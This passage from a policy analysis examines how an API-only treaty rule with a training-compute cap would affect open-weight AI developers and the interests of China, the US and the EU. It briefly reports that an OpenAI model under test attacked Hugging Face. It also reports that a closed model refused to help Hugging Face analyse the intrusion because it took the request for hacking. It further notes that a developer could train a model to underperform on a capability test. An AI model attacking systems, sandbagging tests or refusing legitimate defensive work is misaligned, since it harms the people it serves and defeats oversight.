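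However, inspection costs would probably not shrink in proportion to a company's size. A bill of $3 million for six months would be about 2% of Z.ai's sales, as in the example, but only 0.02% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in sales over the same period. An inspection regime designed for the largest labs could cost a small developer much more than 2% of its sales.

### Whether the rules would end the business model

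People who oppose restrictions on open weights sometimes say that an API-only rule would put open-weight developers out of business, and this is true for some of what these developers do. Nobody else could run an over-cap model on their own machines or host it independently. Other companies could retrain it to build a new product, as Cursor did with Kimi, only if the developer sold retraining as a service. Users would have to accept the developer's prices and terms.

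The claim that a newcomer needs open weights to win users is more doubtful, though it has some support. Few people outside China had heard of Moonshot when it began publishing its models, and developers elsewhere have little reason to trust an unknown company's API. Open weights let them test the model themselves and keep using it if the company fails or changes its terms. Almost 3,700 developers were reportedly waiting to download K3 before it came out.

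But Z.ai has shown that a hosted model can also spread fast. In 2026 it put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode under the name Ox-Alpha, without saying who had made it or letting anyone download it. Within a week it was the most used model on both platforms, and it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Companies usually offer such anonymous test models for free, which makes the result less impressive, but it does show that developers will try a model from an unknown maker if it is good and costs them little. A newcomer could do the same under an API-only rule, though it would have to pay for all the computing itself.

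Several firms have also chosen to keep their best models closed when no rule required it. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Meta, whose Llama models did much to popularize open weights, announced the very large Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 but released only two smaller Llama 4 models. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

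Alibaba keeps its top model closed and releases less capable ones openly, which is roughly what an API-only rule would require of every developer. Alibaba and Meta can adapt to this more easily than most because they already had millions of users and other large businesses when they closed their top models, and neither had to persuade strangers to try an unknown API. Their example is therefore good evidence that an established open-weight developer could live under the rule, but weak evidence that a future startup like Moonshot could.

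Moonshot combines the two ways of selling. On 23 October 2026 it put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale through its apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The API price was $2 per million tokens of input and $10 of output, a third less than K3's launch price and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It also sold a version two to three times as fast for twice the price. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, after cutting hacking material from the model's training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

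For twelve days, Moonshot ran the same business as a closed lab. It had done the same with K3 in July, for ten days. An API-only rule would make that arrangement permanent. Moonshot cannot be earning very much from this period alone, because all its products together bring in about $33 million in twelve days at the rate of $1 billion a year that it reached in August. Most of what it earns from a model must come after it publishes the weights, when customers are free to go elsewhere. Many evidently keep paying Moonshot, since its revenue more than tripled between June and August, and K3's weights were public for all but the first ten days it was on sale.

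An API-only rule is therefore unlikely to bankrupt Moonshot. The company would lose the hosting fees it is trying to negotiate, the businesses that want their own copy of its models, and some of its fame among developers, but it would keep the API and subscriptions that now bring in most of its revenue. The rule would be far more dangerous for a company like Z.ai in early 2025, which had only a small API business and earned most of its money by installing its models for customers.

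### Developers that do not sell their models

Some developers build models in order to publish them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the weights of its Olmo models along with their training data, code and intermediate versions saved during training, so that other scientists can study how a model comes to behave as it does. Grants and donations fund Ai2. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced that they would give it $152 million to build open models for science, with about half coming from Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

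Ai2 has hardly any revenue to lose under an API-only rule, so an example like the ones above would show no loss. But the rule would remove Ai2's reason to train a model above the cap. Scientists could send questions to the model and read the answers, as they can already do with Claude, but they could not look inside it or retrain it to test an idea. Ai2 could still publish its data and code, but nobody could lawfully use them to reproduce a model above the cap.

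The rule would also give Ai2 a new cost. When a nonprofit publishes weights, users pay to run the model. If the weights had to stay on the nonprofit's own servers, it would have to pay for those servers for as long as anybody wanted the model, or charge for access and become something like a small closed lab. A university consortium with a fixed grant would have the same problem, and might well let the model go offline when the grant ran out.

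DeepSeek falls between Ai2 and Moonshot. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models, and it sells an API. 李's commentary on Kimi suggests that DeepSeek cares more about global influence than short-term profit. If so, an API-only rule would not do it great financial harm but would take away most of what it wanted from its models.

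## Which open-weight models a cap would catch

An open-weight developer loses income or influence only if its model exceeds the cap, and published proposals set very different caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list four hard limits on training compute. Scher and colleagues would stop training at 10^24 FLOP and Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would both allow training up to 10^27 but require a licence above 10^25. The treaty that Miotti drafted with Wasil in 2023 set the limit at 10^24, a thousandth of the limit in *A Narrow Path*.

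### Open and closed models at each limit

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute went into AI models, keeps a table that runs to May 2026 and records whether each model's weights are public. Most developers do not disclose their compute, so the estimates vary in quality. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "confident" estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, a "likely" one to within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of thirty.

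| Model | Weights | Estimated FLOP | Grade | Hard limits it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Public | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | Public | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Public | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Public | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Public | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 10^24 |
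| Mistral Large 2 | Public, non-commercial licence | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Public | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 10^24 and 10^25 |
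| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 10^24 and 10^25 |

DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be between 10^24 and 10^25 even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of three. Kimi K2.5 could be above or below either threshold. Inspectors could settle such cases by asking for training records, but for now any prediction of who would be caught is uncertain.

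An older Epoch AI list, from mid-2025, includes 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Four of them now have public weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Grok-2, whose weights xAI published a year after launching the model. The next table combines the two lists and counts dated updates of a model as one model. All the counts are minimums.

| Hard limit | Proposal | Open-weight models caught | Closed or unreleased models caught |
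|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 24 | 33 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 4 | 32 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

The closed count at 10^24 is certainly too low, because Epoch has no figure for most of the smaller closed models. Epoch also lists another 22 models that might exceed 10^25 but that it could not confirm. Even so, a limit of 10^24 catches nearly every open-weight model that a business would consider paying for help with, while a limit of 10^25 catches four models from 2024 that newer and smaller ones have since overtaken.

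Alibaba's habit of keeping its best model closed already puts its own dividing line at about 10^25, between Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Max.

The zeros in the last row are probably out of date for closed models. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. If the largest closed models kept that pace after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they passed 10^27 around the beginning of 2026. An open-weight model at 10^25 would need about three more years at the same pace to reach 10^27. With a cap of 10^27, an API-only rule would for some time cover only firms that already sell through APIs, and would burden nobody very much.

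### The open-weight leaders of 2026

Epoch's table ends before the release of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, and it gives no compute figure for Z.ai's GLM-5. Multiplying the number of training tokens by the number of weights the model uses on each token, and then by about six, gives a rough range for the operations needed in training. Recent open models use only a small part of their weights on each token, a design called mixture of experts. Kimi K3 uses 104.2 billion of its 2.78 trillion weights per token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026).

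Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion weights per token, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below Epoch's figure of 4.2 × 10^24 for the later K2 Thinking, which had more training. K3's initial training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it used the same number of tokens, and about 1.9 × 10^25 if it used 30 trillion. The same two assumptions give 4.6 × 10^24 and 8.8 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 1.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which uses 17 billion weights per token.

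These figures leave out the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follows, which could add a good deal. They suggest that all three models are over 10^24 operations and that K3 is very close to 10^25. A cap at 10^25 might therefore catch K3, Moonshot's best model, and miss DeepSeek's, though whether it caught K3 could depend on how the drafters counted operations.

The longer negotiations take, the more models will exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

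### Staying under the cap

A developer that wants to keep publishing can try to get more ability out of the same compute, and open-weight developers are already good at this. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, DeepSeek-V3 has 133 points and Llama 3.1 405B has 129. DeepSeek used less than a tenth of Meta's compute and released its model five months later. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 to GPT-5's 150 and is also estimated to have used less than a tenth of the compute, though it came out almost six months later.

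Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" since K2. If that is right, Moonshot could now match K2 Thinking with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still over the limit in the MIRI draft, but another gain of the same size would reduce it to about 0.7 × 10^24. Moonshot could then publish a model as good as K2 Thinking without breaking the cap, unless the agreement also stopped the research that produces such gains.

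Distillation takes even less compute. The developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had published. A developer can also do it covertly through a closed lab's API, as Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing in about 16 million exchanges.

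Under a cap that counts only the developer's own FLOP, very little of the stronger model's compute is included in the weaker model's total. If each of those exchanges were 5,000 tokens long and one lab used them all to train a model the size of Kimi K2, the training would take about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula above, or 0.4% of the estimated total for K2 Thinking.

Aguirre's proposal to add the stronger model's compute to the weaker one's would close this gap in principle. A model distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would count as at least 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times a 10^25 cap. But enforcing this would require showing where the training text came from. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could look for text from the stronger model. They would also find AI-written text that the developer had collected from the web, and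 the rule would need to specify how much of that counts as distillation.

An API-only rule would not stop distillation, since a distiller needs only the model's answers. It might even encourage distillation, because developers who could no longer download a strong model would have more reason to copy one through its API.

### A limit on measured ability

A cap based on capability instead of training compute would catch different open-weight models. A limit of 145 points on Epoch's index, just above Claude Opus 4.1's score, would allow the release of Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, which score about 129 each, although both were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It would catch at least six open-weight models that probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, along with about thirty closed models. Since the best open-weight models were only about four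 months behind the closed ones in early 2026, any capability limit strict enough to restrict closed labs would soon restrict open developers too.

Even if nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, this matters little for grandfathering, because over-cap models already exist and inspectors can test them. Drafters could therefore use compute to decide what anyone may train and test scores to decide which existing models need restrictions. A developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on the test, while a FLOP count is harder to fake.

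When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI ability on 30 November, they suggested measuring it by perplexity, a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of five is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

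DeepSeek's models support the first of those objections. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning. Epoch's estimate of the compute rises only from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the score rises from 133 to 140, a gain nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone who measured perplexity before that further training would have put the two models at the same level.

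A perplexity limit would probably favour open-weight developers. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in its K3 report that open models have recently improved much faster through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning than through larger initial training. Perplexity mostly reflects the initial training, where closed labs spend more. The limit would therefore tend to catch closed models first and let through some open ones of similar ability. It would also be easier to check on an open model, because anyone can run the test on a published file, whereas a closed lab would have to let inspectors run it on its servers.

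### Weights that are already public

Whatever measure the drafters choose, they cannot apply an API-only rule to models that people have already downloaded, because anyone who still has a copy can make more. Scher and colleagues concede that it "is not feasible to prevent people from using them".

They would instead limit changes to the model, through the draft's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training. For a model the size of Kimi K2, this is enough to train on about 520 billion tokens, so a bank adapting the model to its own documents would never come near the limit. But DeepSeek's retraining of V3 into R1, which made the company famous, took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP on Epoch's rounded estimates, roughly twice the limit. The draft would forbid retraining on that scale.

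Enforcement would be loose for small groups. Anyone may keep sixteen H100 chips without monitoring. Those chips would need about ten weeks to perform 10^23 FLOP, and nobody would see a group continue past that point. The draft also does not restrict methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, so companies could keep improving the products they build around an old model.

In practice, the rule binds only models that haven't been published, whether or not the agreement exempts published ones. For example, Epoch estimated Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still in training. Under an API-only rule with a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Meta could never publish its weights, but everyone could keep using Llama 3.1 405B, which is also over the cap.

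### The rush to publish

The difference gives developers a reason to publish before the cut-off date. The MIRI draft sets that date as the day the agreement enters into force, which developers would know in advance. Agreements can take years to enter into force after they are signed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START arms treaty in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. A developer could train and publish several generations of models in three years.

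The incentive to publish before the rule takes effect is strong even if the developer doubts that the agreement will happen. In the earlier example, an API-only rule cut the gross profit of the developer that relied on its API from $29 to $20 a year. If its model stays worth selling for three years, publishing before the rule takes effect saves $27, provided the rule doesn't apply to weights that are already public. Developers such as Moonshot normally sell a model for about two weeks before releasing the weights, so publishing at once would cost at most two weeks' gross profit, or about $1.10. That pays off if the developer sees more than a 4% chance that the rule will take effect before it would otherwise have published. For the developer that relied on on-premise work, the threshold is below 2%.

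This calculation leaves out the risk to other people. A developer in a hurry has less time to test a model for dangerous abilities, and it cannot correct a mistake after publication. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, and a company trying to beat a deadline might skip that work.

Closed labs would have little reason to join the rush to publish if they expected an API-only rule, because they would give up exclusive control of a model to avoid a modest loss. Under sealed escrow, though, a lab would lose all revenue from the model, so it might do better to publish it and sell access in competition with other hosts, as Moonshot does. Even threatening to publish would give the lab some leverage over the negotiators.

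Drafters could weaken the incentive by moving the date. If they set it at the day talks begin, publishing during the negotiations would no longer help, but developers would publish when they heard rumours of talks. A date with no warning would work better. The MIRI draft has a similar mechanism, which would let the head of its technical body change the FLOP limits immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk. But that power would exist only once the agreement was in force, so it could prevent a rush to publish before a later tightening of the cap but not before the first cap.

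A retroactive date would go further and treat models published in, say, the year before signature as unpublished. It would not bring the weights back, but it could stop the developer from earning money on them by banning official downloads, paid installation and hosting fees for those models. In the example, the developer would lose most of the $27 it hoped to save, and most of its reason to hurry. The developer would object that it was being punished for something that was legal at the time, and customers who had built products on the model would also suffer.

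Drafters could also name the permitted models in an annex instead of setting a date. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that its parties had to scrap. A list would settle disputes about whether an update counts as a new model, and negotiators could refuse to add anything that a developer had rushed out. Unlike a scrapped warship, however, a published model left off the list would still exist on thousands of disks.

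None of these dates would do much to deter a developer that publishes models for influence rather than income. If DeepSeek mainly wants people around the world to use its models, it achieves that the day it publishes the weights, even if a later rule bans it from charging for the models.

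## Effects on states whose firms publish weights

A rule that stopped DeepSeek from publishing its models might cost the company little money but matter a great deal to the Chinese government. Governments benefit from their firms' open releases in ways that don't appear in company accounts, such as foreign goodwill and customers for other industries. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The United States leads in closed models, but many American firms host open ones, build products on them or sell the chips they run on. France has Mistral, which operates under European Union law.

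The direct loss of income would be small for a country of China's size. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together take in roughly $1.5 billion a year, counting Moonshot at the rate it reached in August and doubling the other two companies' first-half revenue. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), President Xi Jinping's July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, valued the core industries of China's "smart economy" at a trillion yuan or more, about $149 billion. If an API-only rule cost the three developers a third of their revenue, the loss would equal about 0.3% of that value. Alibaba would add to the loss, but it already keeps its best model closed.

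### Foreign chips for Chinese models

American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that China had about 15% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, compared with about 75% for the United States. Developers need chips both to train new models and to run current ones for customers, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the shortage makes it hard for Chinese startups to do both.

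Publishing the weights gets around part of the chip shortage, because foreign users supply their own hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights of Kimi K3 alone fill about twenty chips. An American cloud company that installs a copy uses its own chips, which may well be ones that Moonshot could not legally buy.

Suppose that worldwide demand for a Chinese model would keep 100 racks of chips busy, and that its developer has 60 racks, 30 of which are training a successor. With public weights, the developer serves 30 racks' worth of demand and other hosts serve the remaining 70. Under an API-only rule that barred cloud partners from holding copies, the developer would have to turn away 70% of this demand, or 40% if it stopped training. An American lab in the same position could rent more racks.

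A Chinese developer could also rent or build data centres abroad. But the best chips there are mostly American designs, and Washington could deny them to a Chinese operator. An API-only rule would therefore turn American chip controls into a limit on how many foreigners could use Chinese AI. This is probably the rule's greatest harm to China, and the harm would nearly disappear if foreign cloud companies could run copies of the model on the developer's behalf.

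The other benefits are harder to measure. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may view China more favourably, that Qwen users may buy more from China's cloud companies, and that cheap open models undercut the high prices of the American labs. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives examples of Chinese models' reach, such as Singapore's national AI programme building on Qwen and Huawei promoting DeepSeek in African markets. Under an API-only rule, users could keep the models they already have but could not download better ones trained above the cap. Cheap API access would preserve some of the goodwill, but a government that has built its national programme on a downloaded model may not be willing to switch to a Chinese API.

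### China's promises of openness

The Chinese government has made open source part of its foreign policy. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for making AI technology publicly available under open-source terms. In July 2025, as Geopolitechs reported, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for cross-border open-source communities. WAICO now exists and is based in Shanghai.

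In the July 2026 speech, Xi told governments to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and warned against creating "new historical injustice in AI". Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) presented the speech as a vow to challenge American dominance through open models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 at about the same time, and the *Forum* of Stanford's DigiChina project describes the release as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) sees "open source" and "inclusive AI" as Beijing's argument for its own vision of global governance.

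An API-only rule would weaken that argument. It would not affect the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning systems that Xi promised developing countries, but those countries could use the best Chinese models only through Chinese servers, much as they use ChatGPT through American ones. The effect would depend on where the cap was set, since few Chinese open models exceed 10^25 FLOP but most of the strong ones exceed 10^24.

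Xi also stressed control in his speech. The second of his four points was that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and he closed with a call to keep refining measures against loss of control. Webster argues that Xi's line about openness did not settle the matter. The Chinese phrase for "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and Chinese rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on development and security. On this reading, the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

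### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. It would restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, so exporters would need a licence.

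*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the commerce ministry's explanation of how the controls would apply to models that contain restricted technology. The test is whether the technology itself moves from China to another country. The ministry separates cases in almost the same way as an API-only rule, but it treats those in which the technology leaves China very differently.

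| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreign users | Draft export controls | API-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not covered | Allowed |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, with a near-automatic licence | Allowed |
| Copy on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, licence needed | Forbidden |
| Publication of the weights | Covered, with a near-automatic licence | Forbidden |
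| Weights already public | Not covered | Out of reach in practice |

If the draft becomes law, Beijing will have most of the domestic legal and administrative tools it needs to enforce an API-only rule. Officials could refuse licences for publication instead of granting them as soon as a firm files. They would still need a way to sort models by training compute, since the draft restricts particular technologies and contains no FLOP threshold. The easy licence for clouds that Chinese firms run abroad would also help, because a developer could use such a cloud to serve foreign customers without sharing the weights.

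The ministry's safety reasons for the controls resemble those for a restricted-use rule. In answers to journalists, reproduced in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such tools against critical infrastructure. It also promised to remove outdated technology from the list as the field advances, so the threshold for control could rise over time, as a compute cap might.

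### Whether Beijing will close its models anyway

If the Chinese government would stop its firms from publishing their best models even without a treaty, an API-only rule would burden it very little. There is some evidence that it might stop them. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If those restrictions covered APIs, they would have been stricter than an API-only rule. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, quotes Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy, who thinks that China may decide, as the United States did, that models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities are too risky to release.

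The releases have continued, however. On 22 October, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also assured companies that they could carry on "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public that week (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), and K3.1 Pro followed about two weeks later. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is still allowing releases while making clear that it can stop them.

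Webster finds hacking a more plausible reason for Chinese officials to turn against open releases than dissidents using the models to get around state controls. Webster thinks such use by dissidents is unlikely because the government watches Chinese platforms closely and the most capable models need hardware worth millions of dollars. British and American government testers found that the top Chinese models still lagged significantly in offensive cyber abilities, which may be why officials have let the releases continue.

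The hacking explanation fits the October draft, which is strictest about that ability, and Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data. It suggests that Beijing will first ask developers to remove dangerous skills and will stop publication only if that fails. An API-only rule would then hurt China less as models become more capable, because more of the weights it kept from being published would be ones Beijing would have held back itself.

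For China, joining a treaty would differ from ending open releases on its own. If only China stopped publishing weights, American and European open models would take over its users. Under an international rule, every country would stop at once, and the Chinese models already in circulation would keep their users. But Beijing could reverse its own policy at any time, whereas resuming publication under a treaty would require other governments to agree. A government that wants to keep control of that decision might reject the rule even if it expected to stop publishing soon.

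### The American reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, with scores near the top of industry benchmarks and a far lower price than comparable American models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, officials in Washington then accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much effect on K3.

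Officials then floated several restrictions. The strongest was a declaration of national emergency, which would let the president block commercial dealings in Chinese models under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Others included banning the models from government systems, sending warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and using export controls to limit what American companies could bring in from abroad, an idea Just Security calls puzzling.

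An API-only rule would come close to banning new Chinese over-cap models from the American market. If Moonshot could no longer publish such a model and American clouds could not host it, Americans could use it only by sending their data to Moonshot's servers. Many companies would refuse, and the American government could block the service with far less opposition from American hosts, who would have no business in the model to protect. Chinese negotiators would surely see that they were being asked to accept a near-ban, and would press for cloud partners to be allowed to keep copies of the weights.

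The rule would put the United States at a disadvantage because it would not remove K3, K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4, whose weights are already public. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, no American firm could publish a new model trained with as much compute as K3, so Chinese models would remain the best available for download. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a developer would need two to three years to match K3 under that cap. American negotiators would therefore want a cut-off date before July 2026, which would at least allow the parties to ban paid hosting of K3. Chinese negotiators would want a later date.

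### The American interest in open weights

On 24 July, after the first talk of restrictions, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mistral, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. Microsoft's later copy of the letter lists more than 250 signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation at the time that the Trump administration would restrict open models both for security reasons and to slow the spread of Chinese ones.

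The signatories argue first that open models bring economic benefits. Startups, hospitals and universities can build on a strong model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They say competition also spreads from developers to cloud companies and chip makers, and that customers who hold the weights can adapt the model, keep their data at home and avoid depending on one supplier. Most of the signatories would themselves benefit, since they host, adapt or use open models or sell equipment to those who do, while comparatively few train large models.

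They are therefore mostly suppliers or customers, and it matters little to them whose weights they use. Amazon would keep most of what its customers spent on K3 even after paying Moonshot the share it was seeking. Under an API-only rule that excluded cloud partners, Amazon would earn nothing from a new Kimi model, though it might recover part of the lost revenue by selling more Claude.

They also make a safety case for publishing weights. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as strong as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. An incident described by Just Security supports the claim about defenders. An OpenAI model under test attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose staff asked an American closed model to help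 analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to do the analysis.

The episode shows a drawback of relying on closed models, though a closed lab could reduce it by verifying defenders and relaxing the safeguards for them. An API-only rule would not have taken GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face, because the model's weights were already public. The rule would deny defenders the weights of later models above the cap, which would matter most if attackers had stolen one of those models.

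The letter's signatories also warn that limits on open models would "drive innovation overseas". This argument is weaker against a treaty than against the national restrictions they had in mind, because a worldwide rule that China also observed would leave developers with few places to go. If China stayed outside the treaty, they would be right.

American government policy had until then favoured open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States therefore needed leading open models founded on American values. It left the decision to publish to developers and proposed mainly to widen researchers' and startups' access to computing power. In July 2026 officials complained about Chinese open models, but an API-only rule would apply equally to American ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b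 would exceed a 10^24 cap, as would most successors that a business might want.

The plan has had limited success with the leading labs. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary one-offs that they cannot plan around. It proposes that labs receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security and, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule after independent risk tests. Under an API-only rule, the labs could meet that schedule only with models below the cap. A cap of 10^25 would leave room for a useful programme, but a cap of 10^24 would leave very little.

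On balance, restricted-use rules would probably hurt the American government less than hosting firms, startups, chip makers and researchers. The largest American AI companies already sell through their own servers, and the rules would remove a Chinese competitor that the government was considering banning. The groups that would lose more have shown that they can organise opposition, gathering 250 signatures for a letter in a matter of weeks.

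### France, the European Union and Mistral

Mistral is the only European company that publishes large general-purpose models and competes with American and Chinese companies, though it trails them. The French government treats it as a national asset. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in pressing for lighter rules on such models in the AI Act, while Mistral lobbied for the same thing. President Emmanuel Macron has publicly urged people to use Mistral's chatbot, and the armed forces ministry has an agreement to use Mistral's models.

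The final AI Act is slightly more lenient towards open models. Providers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there.

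Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Mistral Large 2 would not qualify because businesses must pay to run it. Kimi K3 probably would not either, because Moonshot requires large firms that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement. Developers that try to earn money from their weights through the licence therefore tend to lose the exemption.

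The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers may publish these models, but whether or not they do, they must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An API-only rule with a cap of 10^25 would replace those duties with a ban on publishing the models that European law regards as the riskiest. A cap of 10^24 would also ban publication of models that the Act exempts from paperwork because they are open, so the EU would have to reverse part of its own policy.

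Mistral Large 3, published in December 2025 under a permissive licence, uses 41 billion weights per token. If it was trained on 15.5 to 30 trillion tokens, the same rough formula as before puts its training compute between 4 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistral could publish a successor of the same size under the higher cap but not under the lower one.

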